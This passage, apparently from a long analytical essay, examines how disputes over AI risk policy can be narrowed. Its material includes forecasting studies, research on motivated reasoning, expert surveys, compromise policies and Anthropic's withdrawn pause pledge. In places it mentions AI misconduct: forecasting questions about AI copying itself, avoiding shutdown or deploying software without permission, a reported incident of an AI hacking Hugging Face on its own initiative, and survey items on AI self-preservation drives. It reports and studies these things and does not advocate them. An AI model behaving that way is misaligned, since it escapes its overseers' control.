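| Probability that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The compromise probability is about 22%. With base-10 logarithms, the disputants' disagreement is 0.493 now and would average 0.467 after the answer, about 5% less. In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7.

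Blake's estimate would barely change either way, so the gap between Blake and Yael would narrow only if evaluators did not find the abilities and Yael became less worried. Yael can't expect the gap to narrow on average. Using her own probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, while using Blake's 15% it is 20.9. The 5% reduction therefore comes from giving weight to Blake's view that the abilities are unlikely. In the invented example, both Alice and Bob would change their estimates a great deal, so each can expect the other's estimate to move closer to their own.

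Some answers would increase disagreement. The question about the five alignment researchers scored about −10% for its median pair. The concerned participant in that pair would halve a 30% estimate if those researchers became less worried, but would raise it slightly if they did not. Both participants thought the second outcome more likely. The sceptic's estimate would not change in either case, because the sceptics generally did not trust those researchers' judgment about AI risk.

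The 5% figure describes one question and one pair in the middle of the range. Answering a different question, whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software without permission, would reduce the disagreement between one sceptic and one concerned participant by nearly 22%. The researchers didn't ask how people would react to several answers at once. Answering five questions that would each reduce a disagreement by 5% would not necessarily reduce it by 25%, since the events are related and one answer may make another less informative.

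Better questions might exist but are hard to find. Dai and colleagues, who include members of the institute, asked eight language models to write questions relevant to 293 prediction markets, then measured how much the market price moved when each answer became known. The best models only narrowly outperformed a baseline that picked moments at random.

### When, and how bad

The two sides disagreed much less about whether AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

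| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the full thousand years, the median concerned participant put the chance of such an outcome at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. The concerned participants expected most of the risk to fall in this century, while the sceptics spread it across the full period.

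Timing explains only part of this agreement. The final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of about 170, while the estimates for the same period differ by a factor of less than 5 when the question also includes disasters that people could survive. But the gap in percentage points grows from about 20 to 27, and falls to 10 only over the longer period. The sceptics considered a terrible outcome much more likely than extinction, and they expected it to come later.

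The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Yet both sides gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics said such AI might still not take over soon because some important tasks might require people, robots might develop more slowly than software, or society might decide not to use the most powerful systems.

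The answers about displacement are hard to interpret. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement would include people choosing to follow AI advisers that truly served their interests, or gradually turning themselves into artificial intelligences. Two people who expected the same future could give dates centuries apart if they defined displacement differently. He also objected to the emphasis on extinction, which he thought about a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI.

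### What has happened since

The sceptics came from a larger forecasting tournament that the institute held in 2022. In 2025 the institute checked how accurate its 169 participants had been. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well, and much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

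The check gives nobody a good reason to trust one group over the other about 2100. It does give both groups a reason to expect AI sooner than they did before. That should matter more to a sceptic who relies on a long timeline than to one who thinks AI will remain easy to control. But three years of short-term questions are little evidence of how well anyone can forecast the rest of the century. The institute asks how far we should trust a group about 2100 even if it turns out to be right about 2030.

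The events of 2026 bear on several of the 2030 questions but don't clearly settle any of them. The question about a developer disabling its own AI comes closest to being settled. The study's list of power-seeking behavior includes hacking by an AI on its own initiative, which seems to cover the attack on Hugging Face. But the question also requires an attempt to disable or destroy the system that misbehaved, and people could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI's two-week pause counts. Even a clear yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 0.20%.

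The attack is also relevant to the question about evaluators, but that question requires a finding that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. One sceptic warned in 2023 that AI might only barely have these abilities, and that such a finding might prompt people to improve their safeguards.

Another question was whether the United States and China would both belong to an international organization for AI safety standards with a budget of more than $20 million. Their new dialogue and incident channel are steps toward such an organization but do not amount to one. The three concerned participants who had lowered their estimates because governments were paying attention might want to reconsider, since Trump refused in September to slow AI development. It would be useful to ask all 22 participants again, particularly the sceptics who had said real demonstrations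 would persuade them.

### What the study does not settle about policy

The study had only 11 people on each side, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants, while most of the sceptics were expert forecasters who did not specialize in AI. The results may therefore reflect these two communities as much as optimists and pessimists in general. The sample was too small to rank most of the questions reliably, and participants spent only about ten minutes on the majority of them.

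A more serious limitation for policy disputes is that the study was designed to explain a difference in probabilities. Participants did not have to choose a policy or say how high the risk would have to be before they supported one.

We also can't use the answers to work out how much a policy would reduce the risk. For example, the researchers asked about an enforced international pause of at least six months. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9% if a pause happened and about 22% if it did not. Some of that difference, which is more than half the risk, may have nothing to do with the pause, because most participants seem to have considered everything they could infer about the world from such an event. Governments that agreed to a pause would probably also be taking other precautions. To estimate the effect of the policy, an interviewer would have to ask what would happen if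 governments adopted it and everything else stayed the same.

One sceptic said there should be no difference in policy between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Deaths on that scale need not mean extinction, and the two sides did disagree about how likely they were. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%.

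Whether the sceptic is right depends on the policy's threshold probability. Both medians exceed a threshold of 0.5%, but only one exceeds a threshold of 5%. An interviewer can find each person's threshold by naming a specific policy and asking for the lowest risk at which they would support it. If both people's estimates are above their own thresholds, they both support the policy and don't need to agree on the probability first.

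## Checking that the stated premise is the real one

Asking people what would change their minds works only if they know the answer and are willing to give it. Someone can choose a policy first, out of loyalty, habit or financial interest, and find a premise to support it afterwards. The premise may be true, and the person may sincerely believe it, but their support for the policy doesn't depend on it. Suppose an executive opposes a law on AI because it would delay her products, but says her reason is that China would pull ahead. An analyst who took her at her word could spend months establishing that China would slow down too, and she could then object that the law would be hard on small companies.

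Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one already wants to reach.

### Judging a study by its result

The classic demonstration is the death-penalty experiment in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which Jern and colleagues reinterpreted. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. One study compared states with each other, and the other followed states over time. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a better method could not explain why one side preferred a study.

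The students first read only a study's result. They then read about its method, what critics had said and how the researchers had replied, and rated the study on a scale from −8 to 8. The table shows average answers, which Guess and Coppock (2018) reprinted in the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
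| How well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 |

After reading only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty said they had moved in its direction. After reading the details and criticisms, supporters said each study had made them more favorable to the death penalty, and opponents said each had made them less favorable. The details seem to have given both groups reasons to dismiss the result they disliked.

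In 2014, Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got the same pattern, but they argue that it doesn't show that evidence polarizes people. All the students had read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers had relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in reported change. According to Guess and Coppock, no repeat of the study that compared people's views before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some individuals do move to a more extreme position, but infrequently.

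Guess and Coppock's 118 people were among the 686 participants in a larger experiment, according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned participants to read two studies that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, or some other combination. On average, people moved toward the evidence they were given, whichever side they had started on. So someone who calls a study worthless may still have learned from it, and an analyst should pay more attention to what people conclude than to what they say about the evidence.

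The experiment also shows that a belief can change without much change in support for the policy. Guess and Coppock's estimates imply that reading two studies that found the death penalty deters crime, instead of two that found the opposite, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty rose by about 0.7 points among supporters but only 0.2 among opponents. Many opponents probably had another reason, such as the belief that the state should not kill, that no finding about crime would affect.

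### Group loyalty and the reading of numbers

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) suggests why people might protect a belief. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate. But if the opinion has become a sign of loyalty to a group, a person who holds the wrong one can lose the trust of friends or even a job. Each person therefore has reason to believe what the group believes, even if everyone would be better off with accurate beliefs. Kahan and colleagues stress that few facts become symbols of this kind. Americans do not divide along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

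One study showed 1,111 American adults figures that were easy to misread. Some were told the figures showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, while others were told the same figures showed whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. In an invented example, 225 people who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 100 who did not use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 75% of the users got better, compared with 83% of the others. A reader could still think the cream worked, because most users recovered and more users than non-users recovered.

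People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, answers split along political lines, most widely among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that such people use their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suits their side.

Most later studies have not reproduced the second half of this finding. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, ran the test on 2,355 Americans with five political topics, including gun control. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, and the effect was nearly as large after allowing for what they already believed about the topic. But people who were better with numbers were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them.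 Of the ten earlier replications the paper lists, one supported Kahan's result, six did not and three had mixed results.

Politics therefore seems to affect how people read evidence, but there is little reason to think it affects clever people more. These experiments tested members of the public, whose opinions have little practical effect. Amodei's and Huang's beliefs affect what their companies do, so a mistake could do them serious harm. They also have employees, investors and allies who expect them to hold a particular view.

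### Two clusters of beliefs among AI experts

Beliefs about AI also cluster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on AI or had studied it at graduate level. Two-thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements about AI and said when they would like people to build AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

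The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group wanted AGI sooner. On a five-point scale, agreement that we can always turn AI off averaged 3.4 among people who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

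Less concerned respondents also knew fewer concepts from AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the concept of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

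Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they reject its premises. But his data fit other explanations equally well. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the fear may come first. A person's job could also produce both the fear and the knowledge. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship program in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. They know AI safety concepts because of their work, and they probably chose the work because they were worried. Similarly, a person may want AGI soon because they think it is controllable, or may find it easier to think it controllable because they want it soon. Finding out which came first would require surveying the same people repeatedly over several years.

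The link with knowledge is also weak. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risk, but the correlation was −0.23, so either answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance.

Field emailed about 1,090 people, and only about 10% replied. If people with strong opinions were more likely to answer, the two clusters would look more distinct than they are among AI experts in general. So we can't tell from the survey how many experts belong to each cluster.

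Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's views. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only lack information, but the texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached that part of the study.

### Who changed their minds at Harvard

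People who are new to the subject may change their minds more easily. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

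The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but those who had known only a little beforehand were much more likely to change it than those who had known more.

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
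| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

(The one remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before and raised their estimate.)

Before the event, estimates were not significantly related to how much people knew. Afterwards, people who knew less gave higher estimates. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

The experts had probably heard the arguments before, and under Bayes' rule the same evidence shouldn't be counted twice, so they needn't have been closed-minded. The newcomers may have been open-minded, or they may have been following the only speaker they had heard. A sceptic's talk might have moved them just as far the other way. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't rule out that people gave higher answers because they felt they were expected to. One of the two was also the speaker. People reported their earlier knowledge only after the event,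 when those who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they had known.

The survey also can't show whether a change in someone's estimate changed the policies they supported. Its only question close to policy was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, but the statement is so general that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it in 2023.

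### Three tests for a stated premise

One test is to ask whether the person would still support the policy if the premise were false. Double crux uses the same check, but here the analyst compares the answer with what the person has said and done on other occasions.

Amodei does well on this test. He wants to slow down because researchers could use the extra time, and he saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023 because he thought researchers could not yet use it. The test rules out several candidates for Huang, who could accept Amodei's timeline, a Chinese slowdown or a 25% risk of catastrophe and still oppose a speed limit. That leaves his claim that enough testing keeps fast companies safe. He has said that a company should pause if it feels out of control, so the claim seems to affect what he thinks companies should do, but it is less clear whether it affects his view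 of the law. An interviewer could ask him, "If testing could not keep up at this speed, would you accept a legal limit?" If he said no, his real objection would be to the law itself.

A second test is to check whether the policy changed when the premise did. In January 2025, Amodei already expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and he asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China. In September 2026, he also asked American companies to slow down. His forecast had hardly changed, so it can't explain the new policy. He gave two other reasons: AI was now speeding up its own development, and models had become good enough for researchers to learn from. Both reasons describe things that had changed, as we would expect if his policy depended on them. But a reason that first appears alongside a new policy may have been found to justify it, so the analyst should look for earlier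 statements in which he said what would change his mind about the policy.

His move from voluntary standards in September to a law in November is harder to test, because the premise behind it, that voluntary standards would not be enough, is inferred rather than stated.

Huang's reasons changed while his policy stayed the same. In September he wanted America to go as fast as it could whatever other countries did, but he later told Congress that America must win a global competition. If the competition were his main reason, the speed of other countries would matter to him, so his September statement suggests that his policy doesn't depend on the race. However, people often have several reasons for a policy and choose the one that suits their audience.

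The last test is whether people apply the premise even where it hurts their own side. Amodei says competition can make companies reckless. He included Anthropic when he listed companies with incidents, and he promised outside evaluators access without waiting for his rivals. But METR's November report on Anthropic is missing most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it. Amodei thinks the companies have to slow down together, so his argument doesn't require Anthropic to slow down alone, but it does give outsiders a reason to want that evidence.

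Chip sales are a test of whether Huang's stated premise is his real one. If America must win, it has a reason to keep its best chips away from Chinese developers, and Nvidia would lose customers. Someone who wants both an American victory and free sales to China needs another premise, such as the claim that Chinese companies would otherwise build a rival chip industry. That could be true, but anyone who relies on it should have to state and defend it.

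One of Sacks's premises fails this test. He warned that China would race ahead if America paused, yet he told the leading laboratories to go ahead and slow down if they were worried. The American lead would shrink whether the slowdown was required by law or chosen by the companies. A voluntary slowdown might shrink it less, since some American companies would carry on. Still, his objections to suspending antitrust law and to a regulatory approval process explain his position better than his warning about China does. He stated those objections openly, so an analyst only has to notice which of his reasons explains the policy.

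A person can fail any of these tests by being careless, or because the analyst has missed a premise. Passing all three shows only that the premise is the person's real reason, not that it is true.

### The charge of commercial interest

Critics often skip the tests and point to financial motives. Burry suspected that slowing down would help the leading companies. Anthropic is one of them, and a limit on how fast models improve could stop a challenger from catching up. The same charge applies to Huang, because Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies race each other. Kurtz, who warned that dangerous models are already in circulation, sells protection against cyberattacks, and Soares is selling a book.

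A stake in the outcome does make a person's word weaker evidence. Suppose a chip seller would deny that a slowdown is needed 95% of the time if it weren't needed, and 90% of the time if it were. His denial is then only about 1.06 times as likely if no slowdown is needed, so it should barely change anyone's mind. But that ratio is still above 1, so his stake gives no reason to believe the opposite of what he says.

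A speaker's stake in a claim matters more when other people can't easily check it. Amodei's statement that AI was speeding up its own development rested partly on what Anthropic saw inside its laboratories, so his stake was a good reason to want METR's opinion. Huang's claim that testing can keep up with fast development is about engineering, and safety researchers with no stake in Nvidia can check it by looking for cases in which testing failed.

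Critics can easily find a selfish motive for any position. A slowdown might protect Anthropic's lead, but it would also delay the products Anthropic wants to sell. A race would help Nvidia sell chips, but a serious accident could turn the public against AI and leave Nvidia with fewer customers. If Amodei had opposed a slowdown, critics could have said he wanted the revenue. Critics who would suspect him of greed whichever policy he chose learn nothing about his motives from his choice.

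A financial interest also doesn't show that the belief came second, because the order is uncertain, as in Field's survey. People who think AI is safe are more likely to go into the business of speeding it up, and people who think it is dangerous are more likely to join a company that promises to be careful. What a person said before they had anything to gain is better evidence of what they believe than an estimate of what they earn now.

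## Choosing a policy while the premise stays in dispute

An analyst can find the premise that divides two people, confirm that each relies on it, and still be unable to settle it. Governments and companies have to choose a policy in the meantime, even if they choose to carry on as before. The two people can look for a policy they both accept for different reasons, choose one that does tolerably well whoever is right, or agree now on what to do if a stated event occurs.

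### A policy that both sides accept for different reasons

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then drafted an essay that Larsen, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan revised until it represented all their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

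The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work by itself and coordinate with other AI at least as well as top humans. Its writers all expected AI to remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and none expected that before 2029. They thought AI might outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

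They also agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor's framework will have failed or stopped being useful. This narrows the dispute considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that faster progress in AI methods would not change their policy, but here they named a development that would count against their whole view. They don't expect it, because they think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone and would need slow feedback from the real world.

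The policies they share include some that each side supports for its own reasons.

| Shared policy | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fund alignment research, and build controls that work even if it fails | Alignment is essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman | Alignment helps, but other controls will also help manage the effects of AI |
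| Keep today's AI from running critical systems by itself | People might hand over important decisions later, given rigorous evidence that the AI is aligned or under control | People will still have the work of controlling AI and deciding how to use it |
| Watch for rapid AI progress in secret | Automating AI research could cause an explosion of new capabilities | Other limits will probably prevent an explosion, but secrecy would still get in the way of oversight |

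Both sides also want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. Those who expect an explosion of capabilities may want audits for early warning, while those who don't may want them to learn which of society's defenses need work.

They still disagreed about when strong AGI would arrive. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also disagreed about how well benchmark scores reflect real work. The essay doesn't discuss pauses, speed limits, chip controls or freely available models, so their agreement doesn't cover the policies that divided Amodei and Huang.

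The shared policies may outlast the shared forecasts. The essay predicted that AI would speed up AI research before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. People can disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic, but the case for audits holds either way.

Lawyers have long relied on agreements of this kind, which Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called incompletely theorized. People agree on an outcome and a modest reason for it, and leave the deeper theory open. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think people have obligations to nature, because they think the species keep ecosystems stable, or because they think an obscure species might yield a medicine.

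One of his examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members ranked crimes differently. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter enough crime to justify the punishment, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to the amount of crime. The commission adopted neither theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges already gave.

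Sunstein points out that agreement doesn't make an outcome good, and that the commission may have copied the ignorance or prejudice of past judges. An AI regulator who adopted the industry's usual safety practices as the legal standard would run the same risk. But Sunstein also sees an advantage for the losing side, because nobody has rejected its deeper beliefs. Huang could accept a rule on audits without conceding that fast development is dangerous.

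*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to AI policy. It called for cooperation between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about much more capable AI in the future. Both groups might support limits on AI tools that let authorities shape what citizens see and believe. The first would want to protect people's privacy and political independence now, and the second would want to prevent a future government from using such tools to make its values permanent.

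Stix and Maas recommend such an agreement when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and people urgently need a policy. They acknowledge that urgency is a premise some people would contest. They also warn that an early agreement may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy, and that the agreement can break down later because nobody worked out where it stops applying.

Vague wording is another danger. A statement such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" would win wide support but commit nobody to anything. A certification scheme with named safety tests would achieve more, though fewer people would support it. Sunstein notes that legislators often agree that a regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", leaving people who took no part in the agreement to settle what those words require.

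*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, has a similar weakness. Predd and colleagues want to turn a polarized debate into work on concrete strategies. They argue that humanity will gain the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives while living alongside AI, and if rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation, highlights the report's claim that neither America nor China wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.

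Amodei and Huang could both endorse these conditions but would still disagree about the law, because Amodei would add that unlimited speed threatens human control, and Huang would add that companies can keep control at full speed. The shared interest may be more useful between governments, because it gives each a reason to negotiate with a rival it distrusts. The governments would then have to agree on something as specific as the incident hotline.

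### A policy that does tolerably well either way

Two people who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive may still agree on how large the loss from each policy would be if it came early and if it came late. Suppose they are choosing between doing nothing, pausing development now, and having independent auditors test new models, with a rule requiring a pause if the tests find a specified danger. The losses below are invented, and p is the probability that powerful AI comes early.

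| Policy | Loss if AI comes early | Loss if AI comes late | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | 20p |
| Pause now | 5 | 6 | 5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − p |
| Audits with a trigger | 8 | 1 | 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p |

Audits lose less than doing nothing when 1 + 7p < 20p, or when p is above 1/13 (about 8%). They lose less than a pause when 1 + 7p < 6 − p, or when p is below 5/8 (about 62%). Anyone whose estimate of p falls between those two figures should choose audits. The next table gives the expected losses for four readers, two inside the range and two outside it.

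| Policy | Reader at 5% | Reader at 10% | Reader at 60% | Reader at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **1.00** | 2.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Pause now | 5.95 | 5.9 | 5.4 | **5.2** |
| Audits with a trigger | 1.35 | **1.7** | **5.2** | 6.6 |

If the only choices were to do nothing or pause, the threshold for preferring a pause would be about 29%, and the readers at 10% and 60% would disagree. With audits available, both choose audits, even though their forecasts are still 50 percentage points apart. The forecast still matters for the reader at 5%, who would rather do nothing, and the reader at 80%, who would rather pause.

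Audits are not the best policy in either column of losses, so anyone who is certain about the timeline will consider them a mistake. The people who argue loudest in public are often the most certain, which may make a compromise like audits look less popular than it is.

Someone who refuses to put any probability on early arrival can compare how far each policy might fall short of the best one. Audits would lose 3 more than a pause if AI came early and 1 more than doing nothing if it came late. A pause could fall short by 6, and doing nothing by 15. Audits have the smallest maximum shortfall, so they are the best choice under the rule decision theorists call minimax regret. But someone who only wants to limit the worst possible loss would choose the pause, which never loses more than 6, while audits could lose 8. People who distrust probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for existential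 risk, would still have to choose between these two rules.

The agreement between the readers at 10% and 60% is also fragile, because audits win by only 0.3 for the first and 0.2 for the second. If audits turn out to delay useful products, and the loss if AI comes late rises from 1 to 2, audits win only between about 14% and 57%. The reader at 10% then goes back to doing nothing and the reader at 60% to a pause, though neither has changed their mind about AI. Before relying on a compromise, people should therefore ask how much the loss from it could grow before each side would abandon it.

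Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to national strategy in a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. The strategy involves making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. This could appeal to people who disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, but someone who thinks the speed of development is the main danger would want a strategy that addressed it.

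### Agreeing now on what to do later

People who disagree about whether something will happen can sometimes agree on what to do if it does. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, describes commitments to put particular safeguards in place if a model reaches a particular capability, and to delay development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users can't easily get that help and that terrorists can't steal the model.

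Karnofsky offers this as a compromise between people who expect the capability soon and people who expect it much later or never. Both groups can agree to the commitment because each expects to get most of what it wants. The first expects it to bring important safeguards soon, and the second expects little more than some testing.

Both sides also have to accept the test that decides whether the capability has arrived. In the most direct test, people without expertise would use a model and basic equipment to make and release a real weapon, which nobody could allow. Researchers could substitute a harmless pathogen, but these experiments are slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly at these is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may not be dangerous either.

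Test results can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may fail because the testers used poor prompts, or pass because it memorized similar questions during training. Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin, so that the safeguards begin when tests show that the capability is near. A wide margin makes a late response less likely, but it also requires safeguards sooner, which makes the compromise less attractive to anyone who thinks the danger is remote.

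### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted if-then commitments in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. People took this to mean that it would pause if necessary. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the pledge.

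Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND report that said nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

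The first reason closely matches the problem with tests that Karnofsky had described. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

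A disputed trigger also weakens the compromise in the loss table. Suppose arguments over test results stop the trigger from working half the time, and the loss in those cases is 20, the same as if nobody had acted. If AI comes early, the expected loss from audits then rises from 8 to 14. Audits are now the best policy only if the probability of early AI is between about 14% and 36%, so the readers at 10% and 60% disagree again. If the trigger failed more than about 79% of the time, audits would not be the best policy at any probability.

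Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been hard to apply too. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold, and that doing so relied on judgments "more subjective than we would like". The new threshold was AI that compresses two years of progress into one. That could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. Even the clearer wording needs a precise measurement, but the range around METR's estimate for Anthropic includes values above and below a doubling, and METR may have used a different starting period.

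The other two reasons concern rivals and the burden of keeping the commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An if-then commitment lets people postpone a dispute about when a capability will arrive, but it doesn't settle whether one company should stop if its competitors carry on. That second dispute came back when the commitment began to look burdensome.

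The commitment did work while it was practical to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, partly to prevent the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and said that the policy had led it to develop them. In 2026 it kept those safeguards but withdrew its promise about later, more demanding stages. It had left the requirements for those stages largely undefined in 2023, and people can easily agree to requirements before anyone has worked out how burdensome they will be.

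Critics and defenders disagree about how firm the promise was. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments and led work on the new version, defended that version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if others made no similar commitments, but he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

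Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned, and asks how far Anthropic broke its word. A reader discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong quoted Karnofsky's 2024 wording, "if needed, we will delay", and thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Both sides could cite real text, because the general statement sounded unconditional and the exception was in a footnote.

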